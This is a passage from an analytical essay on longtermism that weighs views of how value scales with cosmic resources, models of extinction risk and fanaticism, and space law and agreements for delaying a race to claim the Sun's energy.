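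These shares can be read as the odds needed to justify a gamble. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill define one future as more than twice as good as another if a 50:50 gamble between the first and extinction is better than getting the second for certain. Somebody who values resources in proportion to their quantity should therefore give up a guaranteed, perfect solar system for a one-in-a-billion chance of filling the reachable universe equally well. Somebody with the logarithmic view in the table would want a chance above 40 per cent.

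The solar system's logarithmic share depends on R0, the level above which extra energy starts to matter less, and nobody knows how to choose it. If R0 is 100 million watts, Ord's figure for the first civilisation in Mesopotamia, the share is 48 per cent. If R0 is the Sun's whole output, the share is 1.5 per cent.

The bounded share depends even more on B. A bound raises the solar system's share only if one star's resources are enough to get close to that bound. If reaching half the possible value requires a galaxy's resources, the solar system's share is about as small as it would be with no bound.

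Delay matters less on any view with diminishing returns. On the logarithmic view with R0 at present energy use, losing 54 per cent of the galaxies would reduce the attainable value by only 1 per cent, because the last few doublings of resources add so little. It would take about four billion years for that many galaxies to become unreachable. If value is bounded and the solar system is enough to nearly reach the bound, we would lose almost no value by losing all other galaxies. Bostrom's case for safety over speed is therefore stronger when value grows more slowly than resources, even though the galaxies themselves matter less.

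### Which views are proportional

Many people would reject the one-in-a-billion gamble. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody else. At today's average energy use, those people would need about 0.15 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. It seems strange to call that future nearly worthless just because the other galaxies are empty.

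Moorhouse and MacAskill take this reaction seriously but think most plausible views are almost as demanding. Total utilitarianism is proportional by definition, at least if people use each additional star equally well. They set logarithmic views aside as less plausible than bounded ones, and argue that many bounded views behave like proportional ones.

Suppose the bound applies to the value of the entire universe, including everything beyond our reach. The universe is probably far larger than the part we can see and probably contains a vast number of alien civilisations. If they already have a million times the resources that humanity could ever add, then humanity's whole future covers only a tiny stretch of the curve of value against resources, and that stretch is almost straight. With the bounded formula above, the first star humanity used would count at most 0.0002 per cent more than the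 last. The solar system's share would again be about one part in 10^20.

This argument depends on aliens that nobody will ever meet. Anyone who thinks those aliens shouldn't affect how much a second galaxy matters to humanity can apply the bound only to the difference humanity makes. If that bound is low enough, what humanity does in the solar system alone can come close to it. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that such a view has other serious problems. For example, it can rank one gamble above another that is at least as likely to reach every level of goodness and more likely to reach some.

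A bounded view of value also needs a rule for counting bad things. Suppose good and bad things are counted separately, each up to a limit of 1, and one star's worth of either reaches at least half its limit. If a civilisation fills 10^22 stars and all but one are wonderful, the good things count for almost 1, but the single terrible star subtracts a half or more. The result is no better than a flawless solar system and may be worse. On this view, expansion can add little value and could lose a great deal, especially if Stone is right that some of the settled systems would almost certainly be cruel.

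If the view subtracts the bad things from the good before it applies the bound, one terrible star among 10^22 makes no noticeable difference. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that this version is probably easy to satisfy, but they object that it lets a small change make a strangely large difference. A future with a million galaxies of misery, exactly balanced by enough galaxies of happiness, would count as no better than extinction, but adding one happy solar system would make it count as mostly great.

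They make a good case that only a quite specific view treats one solar system as enough, but they have not shown that this view is wrong. Some readers may find its strange leaps easier to accept than the one-in-a-billion gamble.

People who are unsure might average the views. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, somebody gives equal weight to three views: a proportional view, on which common-sense utopia is worth practically nothing, and two bounded views, which put it at 80 per cent of the best possible future. The average is about 53 per cent. But this method assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best future is the same on all three views. In the 1920s, astronomers learned that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under that assumption, the discovery would have cut the proportional view's weight in any ordinary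 decision to less than a billionth, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call absurd. The alternatives they find more plausible give the proportional view more influence over how much the best futures matter.

### The loss to people now alive

Even without these considerations, a botched transition would be terrible. In 2003, Bostrom estimated that sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive. For eight billion people, that would be 320 billion years. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is equivalent, on average, to saving 80 million people, more than die of all causes in a year. An AI takeover or a permanent dictatorship might leave most people alive, but could take away their freedom and prevent nearly everything they had planned to do.

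Future generations could also be numerous without other galaxies. If the solar system held ten billion people at a time for a billion years, and each lived for a century, there would be 10^17 lives, a million times as many as there have been so far.

People who care mainly about those already alive, however, have reason to accept much less delay for the sake of safety. Bostrom considers a case in which advanced technology arrives soon enough to stop ageing and let some people now alive enjoy the resources of space. Each year of delay would then mean the deaths of people whom the technology could have saved. About 0.75 per cent of the world's population dies each year. If success would save everyone still living and failure would kill them all, reducing the risk by one percentage point would justify about 16 months of delay, compared with 50 million years on the proportional view, which counts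 everyone who might ever live.

The 16 months would be longer if success were unlikely to cure ageing, and shorter if P were already low for reasons that delay would make worse. Bostrom gives no figure of his own. He says only that a utilitarian of this kind has to balance the risk of dying of old age against that of dying in a catastrophe, whereas one who counts all possible lives should always choose safety.

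### Preventing failure or improving success

On the proportional view, the number of galaxies multiplies the value of everything that would affect the whole future, including preventing extinction. The number therefore doesn't show that preventing extinction matters most, although people who accept the view often draw that conclusion from it.

Let S be the chance of avoiding a future of almost no value, and F the share of the best possible value that civilisation achieves, on average, if it does avoid one. T is the value of the best possible future. The expected value of the future is then

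S × F × T

Raising S by one percentage point adds 0.01 × F × T, and raising F by one percentage point adds 0.01 × S × T. The ratio of the first gain to the second is F to S, because T cancels. If astronomers found a thousand times as many galaxies within reach, both kinds of work would become a thousand times as valuable on the proportional view, and their relative value would stay the same.

*No Easy Eutopia* gives an illustration in which S = 0.8 and, in effect, F = 0.1. The world then loses 2 per cent of the possible value (0.2 × 0.1) through catastrophe and 72 per cent (0.8 × 0.9) because the survivors make poor use of the future. The second loss is 36 times as large, but that is the ratio of the gains from solving each problem completely, which nobody can do. It is more useful to compare equal improvements, and an extra percentage point of F is worth eight times as much as an extra point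 of S.

With other numbers, the advantage changes or disappears. According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill put F below 1 per cent in an earlier book. At exactly 1 per cent, raising F by one percentage point would be worth 80 times as much as raising S by one. If F were 80 per cent, the two would be worth the same. The way value grows with resources therefore does affect the ranking, because it affects F. People who think a happy solar system is nearly as good as things can get will expect a high F, which gives them more reason to concentrate on survival than people who expect a low F because they think nearly every star must serve exactly the right purpose.

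The formula treats extinction as a total loss, so the discount for replacement civilisations can further lower the value of preventing it. The two kinds of work also overlap. A dictatorship that wastes nearly everything lowers S, while one that builds a mediocre but tolerable galaxy lowers F, so rules that make it harder for a small group to seize power might improve both. Choosing between such rules and, for example, better defences against pathogens requires estimating how much a year's work or a billion dollars would change S and F, and counting galaxies doesn't help with that estimate.

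## Whether the size of the universe should set priorities

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are a main moral priority. The usual argument, like Bostrom's, is that with billions of galaxies at stake, even a very small chance of changing the future can seem to outweigh everything else. Most critics don't dispute the number of galaxies, but some doubt that civilisation will last long enough to reach them, or that anything people do now will still matter by then. Others think it is a mistake to act on tiny chances, however large the possible benefit.

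### If the danger never passes

If humanity runs the same risk of extinction, r, every year, it has on average 1/r years left. A risk of 20 per cent per century is about 0.22 per cent per year, which gives about 450 years. Ships that left today at half the speed of light would be only 225 light-years away by then.

Now suppose the risk of extinction drops to zero for a hundred years and then returns to its old level. The expected time left rises from 1/r to 100 + 1/r years, a gain of one century whether the risk was high or low. When the risk is high, removing it is more likely to prevent extinction, but the expected future afterwards is shorter, and the two effects cancel.

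In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad (2023) uses models of this kind to argue that pessimism about extinction risk weakens the case for reducing it. If the risk never falls, cutting this century's risk by a trillionth is worth a trillionth of a century of human life. With eight billion people alive, that is less than ten months of one person's life. Thorstad thinks lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more.

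Later centuries could be worth far more than this one if people spread to other stars. If settlers moved outwards in every direction at a steady speed, the number of stars they held would grow with the cube of time. Thorstad calculates what cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth under several kinds of growth, as a multiple of the present century's value.

| Risk per century | No growth | Value grows with time | With the square of time | With the cube of time |
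|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 60.5 |
| 2% | 0.1 | 5 | 495 | 73,505 |
| 0.2% | 0.1 | 50 | 49,950 | 75 million |

Even with cubic growth, the cut in extinction risk is worth only about 60 present centuries if the risk stays at 20 per cent, but more than a million times as much if it stays at 0.2 per cent. So those who think the risk is highest have the least reason to give weight to the value of settling other galaxies, unless they expect the risk to fall.

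Thorstad also doubts that growth will be cubic. Settlement would have to begin soon to make much difference, and demographers' models project a shrinking population. In *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2025) conclude that it is not in standard population models.

### The time of perils

Many longtermists expect the risk to fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought civilisations pass through a "time of perils" between gaining the power to destroy themselves and learning to control it. If humanity gets through and the risk then drops to a very low level, it could survive for millions of years.

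Thorstad models this as N dangerous centuries, each with a risk of r, followed by a much lower risk, s, in every later century. If somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, nearly all of the gain is

f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × 1/s

Here f × r is the extra chance of surviving this century, (1 − r)^(N−1) is the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries, and 1/s is roughly the number of centuries the survivors can expect after that. The next table again gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, with r at 20 per cent. Thorstad's figures start at two centuries of danger, and the first column applies his formula to a danger that ends within this century.

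| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 26.9 | 3 |

Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of the coming weekend, but who will live a long life if they survive it. That person should do a great deal to survive the weekend. Someone who faces the same daily risk for a year will almost certainly die, and might as well enjoy the time they have left.

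He finds the usual reasons for expecting the danger to be brief unconvincing. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but they say little about how wisdom would reduce the risk many times over. In an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, richer societies spend more on safety until the risk approaches zero. But the danger in the model comes from consumption, whereas pessimists mostly fear new technology. Space settlements would help against natural disasters, but Ord puts the risk from all natural disasters at only one in 10,000 over the next century, compared with a total risk of one in six.

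In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the idea that AI could end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other danger, because it raises too many questions for one paper. This is the most important argument to consider for a rapid intelligence explosion. If a takeoff lasts a few years and gives someone permanent control, that ruler could presumably also stop anyone from releasing a deadly virus or building a rival AI. The danger would then end within this century, as in the first column. People who expect a permanent winner on Earth can therefore answer Thorstad more easily than people who expect many independent powers to spread among the stars. But the winner might be a tyrant, and civilisation would then survive for a very long time without being worth much.

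In *Extinction risk and longtermism*, Rendall objects to the assumption of constant risk itself. The Stern Review, a British study of the economics of climate change, assumed a risk of 0.1 per cent a year. At that rate humanity has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving a century but less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years, which Rendall thinks is much too low. People face the danger of nuclear war every year, but they may face the danger from superintelligent AI only once.

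Nobody knows the long-run rate, either, and this uncertainty changes the calculation. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent and a 10 per cent chance that it is one in a million. The expected time left is then

0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 100,900 years

Almost all of this comes from the less likely possibility. The chance of surviving 10,000 years is now about 10 per cent.

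Rendall thinks there may be a 5 or 10 per cent chance that something will make humanity safe for good, and calls this "just my subjective judgement". The reply works with a smaller number. If the chance of the lower rate is only 1 per cent, the expected time is still about 11,000 years. At 0.1 per cent it is about 2,000 years, only twice what it would be with no such chance.

Rendall's *Space settlement and the time of perils* is less persuasive about settlements as a source of safety. It suggests that some settlers would cut off all communication to protect themselves from hostile AI and dangerous ideas, and that only a minority of settlements would have to survive. Commenters answered, much as Ord does, that a hostile AI could reach the settlements too, since even today's spacecraft can get to Pluto in ten years. Settlers on a barren world would also be easier to kill than people on Earth.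 Distance would protect settlements around other stars much better, but they would come too late to make the time of perils short.

### How quickly effects fade

The effects of what people do now may fade even if civilisation lasts. Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of experts' political and economic forecasts fell towards chance about five years ahead. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2023) asks how fast effects can fade before the case for longtermism fails.

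He compares two ways to spend $1 million. Vitamin A supplements in poor countries would provide about 10,000 healthy years of life, based on figures from the charity evaluator GiveWell. Research on preventing catastrophes such as pandemics would very slightly raise the chance that civilisation still exists in a thousand years.

The benefit of the research lasts until some later event cancels it. Another catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the research had saved. If the research had failed and civilisation had died out, aliens or another species might fill the gap. After either event, it no longer matters whether the research succeeded. Let r now be the yearly rate of all such events. The chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt), so the value of the research is

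p × ∫ [E + A × n(t)] × e^(−rt) dt

where p is the extra chance of survival that the money buys, E is the value produced on Earth each year, A is the value produced around each settled star each year, and n(t) is the number of settled stars after t years. The count of years starts a thousand years from now.

Tarsney chooses cautious numbers. He assumes that Earth produces six billion healthy years of life annually, that each settled star produces 300 million, and that settlers set out in a thousand years and advance at a tenth of the speed of light. He estimates p by supposing that humanity could raise its chance of surviving the next thousand years by one percentage point if everyone worked on nothing else for that whole time. A million dollars buys two trillionths of that labour, so p is 2 × 10^−14.

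While the settlers are still inside the Milky Way, the whole expression comes to about

p × (6 × 10^9 / r + 166 / r^4)

At low rates the second term is much the larger, so a tenfold fall in r makes the research 10,000 times as valuable.

| Yearly rate r | Chance per century | Healthy years of life from $1 million | Time by which 99% of the value has arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.5% | 3.4 | 10,000 years |
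| 0.000135 | 1.3% | 10,000 | 74,000 years |
| 0.00001 | 0.1% | 332 million | 1 million years |
| 0.000001 | 0.01% | 474 billion | 5.6 million years |

The research beats the supplements if r is below 0.000135, or about one in 7,400 per year. Tarsney thinks the true rate may well be lower, but finds this far from obvious. If people never leave the solar system, r would have to be below about one in 83 million per year. The chance that another intelligent species evolves on Earth could alone exceed that.

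On these numbers, the case for longtermism depends on settling other stars, but it may not depend on reaching other galaxies. At a rate of 0.00001, nearly all of the value arrives in the first million years, when settlers moving at a tenth of the speed of light are still inside the Milky Way, so another billion galaxies would add almost nothing.

The answer also depends on how much safety a million dollars can buy. Tarsney mentions an estimate by Benjamin Todd that $100 billion could lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. This would make p five million times as large, and the research would be the better choice even if r were 6 per cent a year. At that rate, settling other stars would add almost nothing to the value of the research, but the value of life on Earth would be enough to justify it.

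### Tiny chances of vast gains

Since nobody knows r, Tarsney also averages over several possibilities. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that people will ever settle the stars and, if they do, one in a thousand that r is a millionth or less. Those assumptions make the research 47 times as valuable as the supplements. Adding a one-in-a-million chance that each star will power 10^25 happy simulated minds makes the research more than a hundred billion times as valuable.

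Longtermism comes out ahead, but the result makes Tarsney uneasy because nearly all of the value now depends on a two-in-100-trillion chance that the money makes any difference, and on several other unlikely assumptions being true.

Philosophers call this fanaticism, the view that for any guaranteed good, however large, and any chance, however small, some prize is big enough to make the gamble better. With Bostrom's 10^45 possible lives at stake, one chance in 10^40 of securing them would be worth more than saving 99,999 people for certain. Everybody's priorities would then be set by whoever could describe the biggest prize. According to *Summary: In Defence of Fanaticism*, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill both defend longtermism but regard objections to fanaticism as among the strongest arguments against it.

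Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, argues that the alternatives to fanaticism are worse. Saving ten billion people with a probability of 99.9999 per cent seems better than saving one person for certain. It also seems reasonable to give up another millionth of the remaining chance each time the number of people who could be saved grows enormously. After 14 million such trades, the chance of saving anybody is below one in a million. Each trade looked like an improvement, so anyone who rejects the final gamble has to say that at least one of them was a mistake.

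Wilkinson admits that some people will accept this consequence and stop trading at some point, so he adds an argument about scale. If one gamble is better than another, it should still be better if every prize in both doubles. People who keep this rule but reject fanaticism have to accept sudden jumps, where two chances are as close together as you like, yet no prize at the lower chance is better than a trivial prize at the higher one.

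Wilkinson's strangest argument concerns the distant past. If we judge outcomes by all the value there has ever been, the total includes life in the ancient Indus Valley, and nobody knows how good that was. Wilkinson shows that if this uncertainty is wide enough and has the right shape, adding it to both options makes the gamble better by a very weak rule, because the gamble is at least as likely as the safe option to reach every level of total value and more likely to reach some. So even opponents of fanaticism would have to take the gamble. Yet if archaeologists discovered exactly how good life in the Indus Valley had been, they would return to the safe option, whatever the discovery was. It seems irrational to make a choice that you know you would reverse if you learned more.

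The main answer to Wilkinson is a bounded view of value. Once a prize is close enough to the bound, no larger prize can make up for losing even a millionth of the chance, so the trading stops. This breaks the rule about scale, because doubling a prize near the bound adds almost nothing. Wilkinson objects that an additional happy life should count as much as the first. But he assumes from the start that the value of lives simply adds up, which many defenders of a bound deny. (He thinks similar arguments apply to other views of value.)

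If the bound covers everything that has ever happened, what we should do today depends on how well things went in ancient India. Applying it only to the difference a choice makes avoids that problem, but leads to the odd rankings of gambles that Moorhouse and MacAskill criticise.

Some philosophers prefer to ignore any chance below a threshold, such as one in a billion. This is a bad rule for single donations. Tarsney's two in 100 trillion is a one-percentage-point improvement divided into 500 billion equal shares, and if every donor ignored their own share, nobody would fund any of it. A threshold makes more sense for the effort as a whole. If a government can lower the risk of an AI takeover by one percentage point, its effort is far above a threshold of one in a billion. Funding research into computers made of positronium, an exotic form of matter, in case they can run blissful minds for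 ever (Wilkinson's own example) is a gamble on a tiny chance. The charge of fanaticism is therefore a good reason not to choose projects by the largest future we can imagine, but a much weaker objection to work on AI safety.

### Whether only extinction lasts

Another objection is that the argument works for preventing extinction but nothing else, because extinction is permanent, whereas the effects of a better constitution or a fairer treaty will "wash out" over thousands of years. In Tarsney's model, r is the rate at which later events cancel an intervention's effect. It should be higher for reforms, because later generations can undo a reform more easily than they can undo extinction, or might have made the same reform anyway. If r is ten times as high, and most of the value comes from settling the stars, the benefit is 10,000 times smaller.

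In his essay on lasting effects for Forethought, MacAskill replies by arguing that lock-in could happen. His argument doesn't depend only on AI systems that enforce a constitution. A believer could alter their own mind so that no evidence would shake their faith. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances mostly because older scientists die and younger ones have better ideas. If moral progress works the same way, a society that stops dying, or designs its children to agree with it, could keep its mistakes forever.

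He also expects people to use these powers, because rulers have often tried to make their beliefs permanent by much cruder means. In 1209 Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 there were none left in Europe.

MacAskill estimates that the variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century. Suppose, for example, that the future will be either excellent or worthless, with even odds. A fall of a third would then mean that by 2100, events will have moved the odds to about 79 to 21, one way or the other. That would be a large change, but much would remain uncertain. MacAskill attributes most of the fall to things other than human extinction or an AI takeover. If he is right, events such as a seizure of power or the first division of space would settle more than a sixth of what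 is now uncertain.

He gives no calculation for the estimate. Lasting effects are also useful only if people can tell which ones are good. We can be fairly confident that a sadistic dictator would be worse than a democracy, even in a million years, but it is much harder to judge which of two treaties on asteroid mining will look better by then. The wash-out objection is therefore more convincing against detailed plans for the future than against efforts to prevent a permanent tyranny.

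### Dividing a billion dollars

In *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, MacAskill recommends work on preventing autocracy, governing deep space, and the values AI systems should have. Suppose a foundation has $1 billion for three similar causes: AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), preventing seizures of power, and space governance.

This example assumes a 50 per cent chance that events on Earth decide the outcome, a 20 per cent chance that the contest for the Sun decides it, and a 30 per cent chance that it stays open until people reach the stars. These odds roughly match Stone's 70:30 split if there is a 50 per cent chance of a winner on Earth. The table shows how much spending the whole billion dollars on a single cause would add, in trillionths of the value of the best possible future. The gains are invented, but of the same order of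 magnitude as Tarsney's cautious figure, which comes to 20 trillionths per billion dollars.

| Cause | Decided on Earth (50%) | Around the Sun (20%) | Among the stars (30%) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment | 100 | 50 | 20 | 66 |
| Preventing seizures of power | 80 | 60 | 10 | 55 |
| Space governance | 10 | 80 | 60 | 39 |

Space governance ranks last because it can do little if somebody takes over the Earth before the rules matter. If the three probabilities were 20, 40 and 40 per cent instead, space governance would rank first with 58, compared with 48 for alignment and 44 for preventing seizures of power.

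The foundation does not have to give everything to one cause, since the first million dollars spent on a cause usually does more good than the last. If the gain from each cause grows with the square root of spending, the best division under the original probabilities is about $490 million for alignment, $340 million for preventing seizures of power and $170 million for space governance.

The three causes can also be compared with vitamin A supplements, which help only people alive today. This comparison assumes that the best possible future contains 10^17 healthy years of life, equivalent to a population of ten billion for ten million years, and that supplements do as much good per dollar with a billion dollars of funding as with a million.

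| Use of the whole $1 billion | Healthy years gained | If the future is 1,000 times as large |
|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | 10 million | 10 million |
| AI alignment | 6.6 million | 6.6 billion |
| Preventing seizures of power | 5.5 million | 5.5 billion |
| Space governance | 3.9 million | 3.9 billion |

The supplements rank first in the smaller future and last in the larger one. The order of the other three and the best way to divide money among them stay the same, because size cancels out when they are compared with each other, as it did in the comparison between preventing failure and improving success.

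This works only if value grows in proportion to size and each cause affects the whole of the larger future. Suppose half of alignment's gain came from improving life in the solar system alone. That half would hardly count in the larger future, so alignment would score about 33 rather than 66, less than space governance. More distant galaxies also take longer to reach, so including them favours the gains that last longest.

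The foundation might prefer alignment to supplements even if it ignored the far future. If it could lower the risk of extinction as cheaply as Todd estimates, a billion dollars would save, on average, 800,000 people now alive, compared with about 333,000 for the supplements. Thorstad accepts that some work on extinction may be worth its cost for the sake of living people alone. It would be much harder to justify rules for dividing up the stars on those grounds.

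## Whether expansion beyond Earth could be delayed by agreement

Rules for dividing the stars would do more good if nobody could claim a star before the rules existed. A ten-year delay would put only about two in a billion of the reachable galaxies out of reach, so people who disagree about what will decide the outcome can still agree that some delay is worthwhile. Stone wants a system of government in place before the first ship leaves for another star. People who expect a race for the Sun's energy have a reason to stop anyone from starting it while one country is far ahead. Whether to delay expansion matters least to people who are sure that somebody will win on Earth first.

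Any such delay depends on rivals keeping an agreement, and no present law requires anybody to wait.

### What space law forbids

More than 100 countries have joined the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. Article I makes space free for all states to explore and use. Article II forbids nations to appropriate any of it, whether by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, "or by any other means". Article VI makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space and requires them to authorise and supervise it.

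The treaty has no rule about who owns material mined from an asteroid. On one reading, a mining company owns what it extracts but not the asteroid, just as a fishing crew owns its catch but not the sea. On another, extracting the minerals is itself appropriation, which the treaty bans. An article in The Space Review argues for the second reading and adds that the ban also covers companies, because governments are responsible for them.

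The US Congress adopted the first reading in a 2015 act. The act, now part of the U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs*, lets American citizens own, use and sell any "abiotic resource" they obtain in space, including water and minerals. This right applies only as far as the country's international obligations allow, so the act can't settle what the treaty permits. In 2020 President Trump ordered the State Department to seek foreign support for this policy. His order denies that space is a global commons and rejects the 1979 Moon Agreement, which only 18 countries had ratified and which would treat resources in the solar system as the common heritage of mankind.

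The United States has had more success with the Artemis Accords, a set of principles for exploring the Moon, Mars, comets and asteroids. *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory* (Shaw, 2026) reports that Uzbekistan became the 77th country to sign, on 19 October 2026. Under NASA's *The Artemis Accords* (2020), signatories affirm that extracting resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". They may also set up safety zones around their operations, where others should give notice before doing anything. A zone must end when the operation ends, but a refinery that ran indefinitely could keep its zone.

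The Accords are a political commitment with no legal force, and they apply to civil space agencies. Their list of covered places leaves out orbits around the Sun, except for craft travelling between places on the list.

A United Nations working group is drafting principles for space resource activities. In October 2025 its members had still not agreed on a sentence about whether extracting resources counts as appropriation, as Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) shows. The group planned up to six more meetings and hopes for consensus by 2027, according to the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session* (2026). Even if the group reaches consensus, the principles might not be binding, because a draft preamble from COPUOS, the committee that oversees the group,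 includes bracketed wording under which they would create no legally binding rights or obligations.

### Whether a Dyson swarm would be lawful

The first solar collectors in orbit around the Sun would be lawful under the Outer Space Treaty. NASA's Parker Solar Probe already orbits the Sun and runs on sunlight. A company would need permission from its own government, but the treaty does not limit how many collectors anyone may build or how much sunlight they may collect.

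A swarm that took most of the Sun's light would be much harder to defend legally. It would look like appropriation by use, and it would prevent other countries from using space "on a basis of equality", as Article I of the Outer Space Treaty requires. Its owner could argue that sunlight is not territory, and that collecting it is no more appropriation than mining is. The treaty doesn't specify what share of the Sun's light counts as appropriation or provide a court to decide, so an owner could gradually exceed any reasonable limit by adding one collector at a time.

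The treaty's other safeguards are also weak against a fast-growing industry. Under Article IX, a country that expects to interfere harmfully with others, for instance by shading their collectors, must consult them first but doesn't need their consent. Article IV bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit, and bans weapons tests and military bases on the Moon and other celestial bodies. It does not ban lasers on a free-flying satellite unless they are powerful enough to count as weapons of mass destruction. A country can also leave the treaty on one year's notice. If the number of its collectors doubled every month, it would grow about 4,000-fold in that year.

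The law is clearest about the early stage, when other countries could still stop a swarm but have no legal grounds to do so.

### Limits that would start later

William MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests ways to fill this gap. Governments could ban certain uses of space resources, require international approval for them, or settle for non-binding promises. One example is a rule that, this century, no single country or company may harness most of the Sun's output or claim most of the star systems within reach.

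The limits could take effect only once an intelligence explosion has begun, or once the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the size of the Earth's. Today's satellite companies would lose nothing, which should make the limits easier to agree on.

Both triggers need careful definition. If the space economy includes satellite television and navigation, it could reach 1 per cent before anyone has mined an asteroid. If it includes only what machines mine and make in space, the trigger may come late. Starting from 1 per cent, an industry that doubled every year would match a static Earth economy in 6.6 years, and one that doubled every month would do so in less than seven months. Governments would therefore have to finish writing the rules before the trigger. The start of an intelligence explosion is even harder to date. People would disagree about whether the present speed-up in AI research is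 already the beginning. The company or country furthest ahead would know the most about it, but would also have the strongest reason to deny that it had begun.

Another idea, which MacAskill credits to Toby Ord, is to include a clause in any new space law or treaty requiring international agreement for travel beyond the solar system or claims to anything there. The clause could instead allow such travel only for verified scientific purposes. MacAskill thinks it could pass without much resistance, presumably because hardly anyone now plans to go.

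Countries would give up little by accepting the clause, but it doesn't specify whose agreement expansion would require. If every country must agree, any one of them can block expansion indefinitely. If a majority is enough, a powerful minority may ignore the vote. As an amendment to the Outer Space Treaty, the clause would bind only the countries that accepted it. It would also work only if inspectors detected a fast probe before it left.

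MacAskill also wants new commitments to expire unless governments renew them. Nobody yet knows how to divide the stars fairly, and a permanent rule would lock in today's guess. Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution should lapse after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. The satellite organisation Intelsat began under interim agreements, which helped persuade other countries to join the American-led project. Talks on permanent agreements started five years later, and those agreements took effect four years after that. During an intelligence explosion, 20 years might be far too long, so MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after AI systems have done a certain amount of computation.

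An expiry date also lets countries prepare for renewal. MacAskill worries that they would spend heavily on gaining influence before each renewal, and that whichever country had pulled ahead by then would get better terms.

### What a lower ceiling would achieve

MacAskill estimates that if countries agreed to leave unclaimed space resources alone in the near term, an industrial explosion would stop at about a billionth of the level it would otherwise reach. This is because the Sun gives off about 2.2 billion times as much energy as the Earth receives from it.

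Energy use could double about 13 times from its present level before it equalled all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and another 31 times before it equalled the Sun's output. The agreement would rule out the last 31 doublings and allow the first 13, although waste heat would probably stop growth on Earth before the thirteenth.

An agreement to delay expansion beyond Earth would limit how far industry grows, but not how fast. Thirteen doublings on Earth would still be an 8,000-fold increase, far more than a leader needs to pull away from its rivals in Davidson's model, so the agreement would not prevent somebody from winning there. But it would prevent the leader from making a temporary lead permanent by claiming the Sun.

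### The temptation to cheat

The obvious objection to any delay is that it rewards whoever breaks it. Suppose the United States and China each choose between waiting and racing into space. The numbers below are invented, and show how good each result is for the United States first and for China second:

| | China waits | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States waits | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| United States races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

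Whatever the other side does, each does better by racing, so both race and get 1 instead of 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma.

The result can change if the two face the same choice every year. Suppose each values next year's result at 90 per cent of this year's. If both wait for ever, each gets 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30. If one cheats, it gets 5 in the first year, but the other then races too, and the cheat gets 1 in every later year. Those later years have a discounted value of 9, so the cheat's total is 5 + 9 = 14, and waiting is better for both.

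That calculation assumes that the victim can still respond. Let q be the chance that a year of cheating gives the cheat a permanent advantage, so that it goes on getting 5 every year. Cheating is now worth

14 + 36q

This exceeds 30 when q is above 44 per cent. An agreement between rational rivals can survive some chance of a successful breakout, but not a large one, and each side must also believe the other sees the odds the same way.

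MacAskill is fairly optimistic about such an agreement. He thinks the two governments would soon discover each other's cheating, which would make this a repeated game. He also expects most leaders to dislike very fast growth, since people at the top have the most to lose when an economy doubles every six months. One country could start by pledging to build only a certain amount of new power generation each year, and the other could match it.

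Fin Moorhouse sets out the conditions for this kind of cooperation in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). Each side must be able to see what the other has, no single act of cheating can be decisive, and both must care enough about the future. The Cold War's Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty helped with the second condition by limiting defences so that each side stayed vulnerable to the other's missiles. Similarly, two countries with industry in space might agree to leave their collectors easy to destroy.

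Short doubling times make the second condition much harder to meet. A country that hides its collectors for six months ends up with 1.4 times as many if they double every year, and 64 times as many if they double every month. An agreement is therefore most likely to work while machines still multiply slowly.

### What inspectors could see

Inspectors could see most of the early steps toward expansion. Early-warning satellites detect rocket launches, and nobody can easily hide a launch site, a chip plant or a large power station. The SALT and START treaties on nuclear arsenals relied on satellites and on-site inspections, and similar methods could keep track of rockets and robot factories. MacAskill thinks these will be easier for governments to regulate than AI software, because they are visible and take longer to build.

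The Outer Space Treaty gives countries few rights to inspect a swarm in open space. Article XII opens stations on the Moon and other celestial bodies to visitors from other member countries, on a reciprocal basis and with notice, but it doesn't cover stations in open space. Article XI requires countries to report on their activities only as far as is "feasible and practicable". Article X requires them to consider requests to watch their spacecraft in flight, but they can refuse.

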